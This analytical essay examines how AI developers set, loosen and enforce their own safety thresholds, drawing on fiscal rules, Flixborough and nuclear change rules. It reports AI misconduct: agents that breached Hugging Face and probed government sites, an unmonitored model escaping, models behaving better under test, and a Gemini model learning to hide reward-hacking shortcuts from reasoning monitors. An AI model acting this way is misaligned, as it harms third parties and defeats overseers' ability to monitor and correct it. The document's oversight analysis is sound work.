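The weak point of an error budget is that the company chooses the target and can lower it. Under the example policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer, who usually wants the releases too. The evidence for error budgets is mostly engineers' descriptions of their own practice, not comparisons between teams with and without a release freeze. Error budgets also only work for failures that are frequent, countable and minor. An AI developer cannot tolerate a set number of catastrophes each month, so its trigger has to count earlier, less harmful events.

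### What a trigger for an AI developer could look like

The illustrative trigger described here uses invented numbers and is not any company's policy. It continues the earlier example of a model that sometimes opens files outside its assigned workspace.

Before staff may use a new model, the company runs it on 10,000 varied tasks. Software that the model cannot alter counts every run in which the model uses a file, password or network address without permission. The company must be 95% confident that the true rate of such runs is below 1 in 1,000.

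At a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the test would produce ten violations on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. Five or fewer would turn up about 7% of the time, which is too often. So four violations pass and five stop the launch. This puts the burden of proof on the launch, as the lightning rules do, and it has a price. A model with half the permitted rate would average five violations and fail 56% of the time. The company could reduce these false alarms by running more tests, which costs money but no safety. (The calculation treats runs as independent, which they would not be if agents left one another notes.)

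| Design choice | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| What follows automatically | The system that grants staff access refuses the model; nobody has to decide to stop |
| Who may amend the limit | A board committee with an outside member, after advice from people who do not report to the launch team |
| How long it takes | 30 days, and the new limit applies only to models whose testing has not begun |
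| Who is told | All research staff and any outside evaluator at once; the public within the 30 days |
| Escape clause | Seven days' restricted use to contain an active attack or repair a dangerous fault, with a report afterwards |

The most important rule in the table is that a model already in testing cannot benefit from a new limit. A manager whose model has just failed then gains nothing by arguing for a looser limit, and anyone who still argues for one probably has a better reason than getting that model to pass.

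A model could stay within a fixed limit without being any safer. Its developer could train it on the test tasks, or the model could recognise a test and behave better during it. Less visibly, the developer could widen the model's permissions, so that fewer of its actions count as violations even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The developer would therefore have to fix the list of permissions along with the limit.

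### Do organizations keep to limits they set for themselves?

The best evidence comes from fiscal rules, which are standing limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending, often set in law or a constitution. As with a safety threshold, the benefit of breaking a fiscal rule is immediate, and any harm comes later.

*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) pooled 30 studies and found that fiscal rules appear to restrain deficits, but that the effect is weaker in studies that deal with selection bias. The bias arises because thrifty governments, which would have borrowed less anyway, are more likely to adopt fiscal rules. Similarly, when a safety-minded AI company publishes strict thresholds, it is hard to tell whether the thresholds changed its behavior.

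In *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (2019), Caselli and Reynaud used data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015 to test whether fiscal rules improve budgets or thrifty governments are just more likely to adopt them. They used the spread of rules among neighbouring countries to isolate adoptions that owed more to imitation than to thrift. Once they did this, the average benefit of having a rule disappeared, but rules that scored well on an index of design still improved budgets. The method assumes that neighbours' rules affect a country's budget only by influencing that country's own rules, which is debatable because neighbours also share recessions. Still, the result fits the view that a limit's effect depends mostly on its details.

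A cleaner test comes from Italy, which imposed fiscal rules on its municipalities in 1999 and relaxed them in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) compared towns above and below that size, before and after the change, and found that relaxing the rules increased deficits. The towns had not chosen the rules, so selection is unlikely to explain the result. For the same reason, the study is better evidence that limits imposed from above can bind than that self-imposed limits can. The philosopher Jon Elster, who had earlier compared constitutions to Ulysses tied to the mast, argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that what looks like a society binding itself is often some people binding others. A chief executive can impose a limit on a product team, but a limit that binds the chief executive has to come from a board, a regulator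 or a contract.

Experiments on individuals offer weaker support because individuals don't face competitors or shareholders as companies do. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but people offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. In another Philippine experiment, *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let savers choose their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted. They may have set their penalties too low, which would fit John's data. Companies writing their own safety rules may also set penalties too low.

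### Between too easy and too rigid

A rule adds almost nothing to its owner's good intentions if the owner can change it in an afternoon. Making a rule too rigid is a less obvious mistake. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required the federal deficit to fall to zero by 1991 and threatened automatic spending cuts if it did not. As the targets became painful, Congress moved the date to 1993, and in 1990 it replaced the scheme.

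People may also keep a rigid limit in place but change what counts toward it. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, found that European Union governments under pressure from the deficit limit had shifted borrowing into items that the official deficit figure left out. For safety, this may be worse than openly repealing the limit, because outsiders continue to trust the reported number.

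Germany's borrowing limit went through most of these stages. The constitution has limited federal borrowing since 2009, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. Parliament used the limit's emergency clause for the pandemic in 2020, and used it again in 2021 and 2022. The government then tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the constitutional court struck this down in November 2023. Parliament responded late that year by declaring an emergency for 2023 as well. In March 2025 it amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending. The emergency clause let Germany respond to a real shock without abandoning the limit, but each use made the next request easier to imagine, and only a court stopped the boldest one.

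An AI developer's first thresholds will often be wrong because nobody has much experience setting them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have already had to reconsider theirs. If there is no official way to correct a threshold, people may be tempted to reinterpret it instead. It is safer to have a slow, public process for loosening thresholds that requires evidence, provided that the company can tighten them quickly and someone outside the launch team counts how often it loosens them.

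## What happened when AI developers' own thresholds came under pressure?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds in 2023, when no model was close to reaching them. By 2026, each company had models near or past those thresholds. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, having never paused under it. OpenAI announced that a model had reached its highest danger level, delayed part of the work for a few weeks, released the model and began rewriting its framework.

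### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set out the protections each level needed. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the protections its models needed.

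Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also had to publish a change before acting on it. But nobody outside had to agree, there was no waiting period, and Anthropic did not have to show that a new rule was as safe as the old one. Anthropic's (2026) public change log lists eight versions up to May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July.

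The first rewrite, in October 2024, changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Under Version 2.0, staff could choose the tests, which Version 1.0 had prescribed, and were expected to write an affirmative case, an argument from the evidence that the model was still below the threshold.

Anthropic drew its reasons from a review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to leave the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

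That is a fair reason to stop writing test tasks into a policy, since such tasks can go out of date in months. The new six-month interval is harder to defend. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, poorer tests, but it doubled a deadline that it had missed by only three days. No safeguard in use became weaker, but the trigger was now an argument that Anthropic's own staff wrote and its managers accepted.

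In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's original commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic replaced it with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, which is true, but a company can still set a test for each ability in advance. The same version also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

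The change of 14 May 2025 looks worse. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Until then, the only thieves the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

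Anthropic called this a minor revision in its log and described the change there without justifying it. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led the writing of version 3.0, has since explained that staff had understood the standard in different ways. Karnofsky also thinks it was unrealistic to stop technical employees with authorized access to the weights in the time available. That may well be right, but a company that had lowered the standard to fit what it had managed to build would give the same explanation, and the timing resembles NASA's redefinition of a failed turbine blade. Security did rise that month, because ASL-3 was stricter than the previous level, but it rose to a lower standard than the one Anthropic had set itself.

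### The end of the commitment to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misalignment, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

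Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic kept only the higher of its two old thresholds for AI research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A drifting organization would also remove a limit just as it became hard to show that a model was below it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to require one, and that report covers similar issues.

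Version 3.0 also ended the commitment to pause, removing Anthropic's description of the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It made strong security against theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still committed itself unconditionally to ASL-3 protections, and it added a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which cover some models that only its staff use. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. The change reduced the protection it had promised for more dangerous future models.

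Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, which it, like any company, could already do. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside review of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's official argument is that the risk from AI depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped and the others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

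Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design. The first policy assumed that a model would cross a recognizable line from safe to dangerous. In practice, there is a wide grey zone where a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model gave little help with biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that if a company pauses inside the grey zone, outsiders will think it is raising a false alarm.

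NASA's lightning rules require launch teams to hold when in doubt. The weather usually clears within minutes or hours, but an AI developer following the same rule could wait years for the evidence needed to resolve its doubt.

The policy also listed protections without much regard to whether they were feasible. Its higher levels implied security against state-backed thieves, and the research organization RAND has concluded that the strongest form of such security is not currently possible. Even at ASL-3, the emphasis on a few demanding measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the network, may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best where its goal was ambitious but achievable. It got many separate teams to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and he doubts this would have happened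 without the policy. Karnofsky is an insider with a stake in the policy, but his account is some of the best available evidence that a written threshold changed what an AI company did.

Finally, if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could halt the company, everyone involved is under pressure to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

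The pressure is surely real, but Anthropic could have relieved it without removing the consequence. It could have had someone with no stake in the launch interpret the test results, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than the operator, authorizes a reactor's restart.

### What the critics replied

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break the policy silently later, but he complained that people had relied on the promise. When a critic once objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the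 company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who pointed this out were often dismissed.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, largely conceded the point. Thomas wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved, and that this showed poor judgement. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. The two sides therefore agree more than the tone of the argument suggests, and mostly disagree about what Anthropic owes for having made the promise and how far anyone should believe the next one. Mowshowitz would now call such statements intentions rather than commitments.

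Chris Painter of METR, the evaluator that investigated the July incident, welcomed the new reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too slowly for any single moment to set off an alarm. When a Risk Report finds slightly more risk than the last one, readers are tempted to compare it with its predecessor, as NASA's reviewers did with the O-rings.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the commitment and pause, or keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, which would reward Anthropic for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. The third choice was to drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer this choice, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker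 commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic is assessing itself.

Their list leaves out a fourth choice, keeping a narrower commitment that Anthropic could honour. They nearly propose this when they suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

### What OpenAI's framework required at the "Critical" level

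OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The version in force during 2026 dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Fortune (2026) described the Critical requirement as a commitment to pause development while the company worked out further protections. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and top leadership can accept or reject its advice.

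A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

By that definition, the models behind the July incident may already have been Critical, since their unauthorized attack on Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws closely resembles the second condition. OpenAI did not classify them that way. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI later named Astra, which had no part in the July attack, as the first model at the Critical level.

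That classification is defensible because Hugging Face is one company, it may not count as a hardened target, and hundreds of agents worked on the attack together. But the second condition does not require many targets or limit the number of agents. Nobody can measure whether a target is "hardened" or a strategy is "novel", so the answer depends on who is judging. If people can reasonably disagree about whether a real break-in met the threshold, they will find it even harder to apply the threshold to test results.

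OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When a company bases its precautions on its estimate of a model's ability and that estimate is too low, it leaves out precautions that might have revealed the mistake.

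### What OpenAI did about Astra

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold, and announces changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
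| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| By 11 September | Has released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Delays the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Ends the September pause |

OpenAI deserves credit for how it handled the first step. It acted while still unsure, instead of waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. It published the finding the day after reaching it, and it did not change the definition of Critical to keep Astra below that threshold. It also accepted the overhead of new monitoring, which, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

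If the framework required OpenAI to pause development, the company only partly complied, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. If it required sufficient safeguards during development, the work could continue, but OpenAI itself decided what was sufficient. The company had set the threshold years earlier, but when a model reached it, OpenAI was still working out what should happen next. It wrote many of the new security requirements in the weeks after the July incident.

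It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two weeks later, described the two-week training pause as following the incident. OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra that lacked the stricter controls is better evidence that the threshold mattered, because the company tied that decision directly to the Critical finding. But nobody can say what OpenAI would have done if a model had crossed the threshold when there was no break-in to explain.

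OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on tests it had run itself. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted tempting targets around them. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

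These are large improvements on the behaviour that had caused the trouble. But according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for the release that the model's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor, and OpenAI was relying on monitors that read it.

### The September pause and the new framework

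Twenty-three days after restarting its large run, OpenAI stopped again after a research model had gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites during the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

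A containment failure caused this pause. No capability threshold was involved, and Astra was already at the top level for cybersecurity, so it had none left to cross there. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a week later was similar. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The bar concerned the model's behaviour, which the framework's definition of Critical does not measure.

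This gap supports OpenAI's case for rewriting its framework. The company wanted it to cover safeguards during training as well as release, and to better reflect what future models could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the July breach.

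Outsiders should be suspicious when a developer rewrites its safety rules in the same month that a model reaches the top threshold. In this case the announced changes mostly added requirements, and OpenAI judged Astra under the old definition. But in late September the company still had not finished the new rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. It offered initial guidelines and said that a framework to codify them was still in progress. In the meantime, the people deciding when to resume training were also deciding how strict the new rules would be.

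### How far does competition explain the outcome?

Invented figures can illustrate the competition objection to unilateral commitments. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, four of the five points remain, and it loses customers, staff and influence. Each company can truthfully argue that its own point is small, but if they all act on that argument, none of them will stop.

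Anthropic and OpenAI had both made exceptions for rivals' behavior in their policies before they had to decide about a particular model. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and reserved the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals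 do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky doubts that it would work for each company to promise to stop if the others do, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only a law could make all of them stop. Critics such as Mowshowitz reply that Anthropic's leaders have done too little to argue for such a law, and that political will depends partly on what leading developers say in public.

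OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly tests the objection that a leading developer cannot realistically stop alone. The objection seems too strong, because OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work twice within three months without waiting for its rivals to do the same. When OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic's position was that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But one of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and some work continued during the first pause, whereas Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also seems to have seen a limit to acting alone. In September, he discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI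 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules.

Competition probably explains why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will promise a long unilateral pause, but it explains much less about the other problems. A company with no rivals could also have written a threshold that nobody could measure, or promised security that nobody could build. Competition also didn't force OpenAI to leave its response to a Critical model so vague. It may partly explain why Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025, since commercial pressure may have set the release date, but Anthropic had known since 2023 that it would need the standard.

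Neither company clearly passes or fails the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for distinguishing learning from normalization. Anthropic became less willing to commit itself to stopping, but more willing to publish its reasoning. OpenAI loosened its framework in 2025, then tightened its practice in 2026 after an accident.

The evidence supports making smaller, more detailed promises. A developer could commit unconditionally to pausing for a few weeks when a model crosses a threshold or escapes containment. It could specify beforehand what evidence would end the pause and who outside the launch team would judge that evidence. OpenAI has shown that a leading company can survive a pause of that length. A longer pause would have to depend on what rivals do or on a law that binds all developers.

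## Should every relaxation of a safeguard need a written justification and formal approval?

A safety framework sets limits for a few dangerous abilities, and outsiders notice when a developer changes one of those limits. Most relaxations are much smaller. For example, an engineer might turn off a filter that is interfering with a test, or give a group of agents one more network permission. OpenAI had a sensible reason for switching off some safeguards in the tests that led to the July 2026 incident.

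Chemical plants have the same problem, because staff alter them all the time and a small alteration can be deadly. The industry uses a process called management of change, which requires review and authorization before anyone alters equipment, procedures or safeguards.

### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the north of England, made the raw material for a type of nylon. Cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long.

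An earlier improvised fix had probably helped cause the crack. Mundy recounts in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that staff had dealt with a previous small leak by spraying cooling water onto the outside of the reactor. The water contained nitrates, which can crack stressed steel.

Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and restart. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), found that only one person at the meeting was seriously concerned about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked or inspecting the other five. Everyone regarded the pipe as "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

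The openings were 28 inches across, and the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but the pipe they built had two bends and a flexible joint, called a bellows, at each end. The pressure pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. Nobody calculated whether the bellows or the bent pipe could withstand this force. The bellows manufacturer's guide warned clearly against this arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff had finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March, a day after the meeting.

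The plant then ran for almost two months without obvious problems. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and would have killed many more on a working day. It also damaged 1,821 houses.

The plant's safety valves opened at 11 bar. Before the change, operators could let the pressure run a little high during start-up, because the valves would release any serious excess before something broke. The new pipe removed that protection, although nobody had changed the valves. Later calculations, reported in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, indicated that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, before the valves opened.

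The Flixborough inquiry cleared everyone of knowingly taking a risk, much as Vaughan cleared the staff at NASA, and concluded that the desire to resume production had led them to overlook the danger. A written justification would have done little good unless someone competent had read it, because the post of works engineer had been vacant since early in the year and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to insist on a delay.

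### What a US plant must settle before a change

According to Mundy, few people appreciated the idea of management of change in 1974. It became a legal duty in the United States with OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the federal workplace safety agency. The relevant paragraph, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), appears in full in DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), a chapter of an Energy Department handbook. Employers must have written procedures that settle five matters before any change:

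- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- what has to change in the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The Flixborough managers had an answer to only one of these questions. They knew roughly why they wanted the pipe, but answering the second question properly would have required someone to calculate the forces on the bellows.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a replacement that satisfies the original design specification. A company can replace a worn valve without review if the new one meets the same specification, but a cheaper valve made of a different steel needs review even if it looks identical. The exemption keeps the paperwork manageable, but it works only if the specification is complete. If the specification omits the type of steel, for example, nobody can tell from it whether the new valve is equivalent.

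Temporary changes need formal review too. CCPS's *Flixborough—30 Years Ago* (2004), a one-page bulletin from an industry safety centre, tells plant workers to evaluate every change, "even temporary ones". People tend to examine a temporary change less carefully because it won't last long, but a pipe that is too weak can fail on its first day. OSHA's guidance also warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent unless someone sets and enforces a time limit.

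Employers must also tell affected workers about a change and train them before restarting. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's safety documents, a pre-startup review must confirm that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are ready and the training is done. The review catches a common problem, in which a crew builds something different from what reviewers approved.

### When a nuclear plant may decide for itself

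A US nuclear plant's technical specifications cover only its most important limits. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, governs changes to everything else in the plant's safety analysis, the document that describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. The operator may make a change without NRC approval unless it meets any of eight criteria. One criterion is "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already studied. Others cover worse consequences, a new type of accident, and a departure from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis.

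The criterion about methods is especially useful for AI because a developer can make a model look safer by changing only how it tests the model. Under a similar rule, a new way of scoring a dangerous-capability test would need as much scrutiny as a weaker filter.

An operator that decides a change does not need approval still has to justify that decision. NRC guidance requires a written evaluation for each such change and a summary report at least every 24 months, so the regulator can check later whether the operator judged its own changes too leniently.

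The word "minimal" is itself a relaxation. Under the older test, which asked whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", operators could need approval for even a trivial increase in risk. The NRC (1999) described its staff's proposal to drop that term and allow minimal increases. This was sensible, because a rule that treats a trivial increase like a serious one wastes reviewers' attention. But small increases add up. Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed broadly treats a rise in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the gap between the present figure and the regulatory limit. Seven such changes in a row, each using the full allowance, would leave

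0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

or about half of the original gap, and none of the seven would have needed prior approval on that ground. An AI developer with a similar rule should therefore measure each change against the last state that an independent reviewer approved. Otherwise "minimal" comes to mean "minimal compared with last month".

### Switching off a filter for two weeks

To see how the procedure could work, suppose an AI developer has a model that 900 staff use, and a misuse filter screens every request and blocks those for help with weapons or hacking. Six evaluators want to test how much the model knows about dangerous biology, but the filter blocks 70% of their questions. They ask for permission to switch it off for two weeks.

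The specification requires the filter to screen every request and block the forbidden ones, so switching it off or raising the score at which it blocks a request is a change. The evaluators might not see this, since the model and the filter's code stay the same. Restarting a crashed filter with the same version is a replacement in kind. A newer version would count as one only if the specification listed what the filter has to block and the new version passed the same tests.

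The request soon narrows when the team has to answer the question about technical basis. Only six people need unfiltered access for the evaluation, but the first draft would give it to all 900 for 14 days. That is 12,600 person-days of exposure, compared with 84 if the exemption covers only the evaluators' accounts. The team loses nothing by accepting the narrower version, and might have proposed it themselves if anyone had asked.

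Answering the question about safety impact reveals that the security team's alerts use the filter's scores, so switching off the filter would also switch off the alerts. This dependency is like the one between the pipe and the safety valves at Flixborough. The revised plan keeps the filter scoring every request but stops it from blocking the six accounts.

| Question | What the approved form records |
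|---|---|
| Technical basis | With the filter on, the test would understate what the model can do |
| Safety impact | Six people, or a thief using one of their accounts, could get dangerous answers |
| Procedures | The six accounts use a separate copy of the model without internet access; on-call staff receive a list of everything the test permits |
| Duration | 14 days, after which blocking resumes automatically |
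| Authorization | The head of safeguards signs, after comments from a security engineer and a reviewer outside the evaluation team |
| Monitoring | A security engineer reads the log daily; a request outside the registered question set, an added account or an attempt to reach the network restores blocking at once |
| Restoration | A second engineer tests the filter, closes the exemption and signs |

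The head of evaluations does not sign, because that person wants the results. If the company's safety case for using the model internally assumes that the filter is always on, the head of safeguards cannot approve the exemption alone. The request goes to whoever accepted the safety case, much as a change that meets one of the nuclear criteria goes to the NRC.

The list for on-call staff may be the most valuable item in the table. If OpenAI's on-call staff had had such a list on 27 June, they could have checked whether the test permitted the agents' message board.

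Restoring the filter should include testing it, since some requests can still bypass it when the setting reads "on". Suppose one server in ten kept the exemption by mistake. If the second engineer sent ten forbidden requests to randomly chosen servers, there is a 0.9^10 ≈ 35% chance that all ten would reach working filters and the mistake would go unnoticed. With 50 requests, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The engineer should also test the six accounts directly, since they are the most likely to have kept their exemption. These tests are the equivalent of a pre-startup review and take minutes.

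### Changes that nobody meant to make

An approval form works only if somebody knows they are making a change. Google's account of a training mistake, published in October 2026 with the safety material for its Gemini 4 Argon model, shows how much can go wrong when nobody knows.

During training, a model gets a score for each attempt at a task. Sometimes it finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, so developers may add a penalty for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed a case in which this penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

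The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts silently, without mentioning them in its reasoning. By the end it took 36.4% silently. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were about four silent shortcuts at the end for every one at the start:

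1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have seen a marked improvement. The accident was worse than an ordinary bug because it damaged the means of detecting it. OpenAI's monitors also read models' reasoning, so a similar mistake there could weaken a safeguard the company relies on.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. According to Cheng, Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

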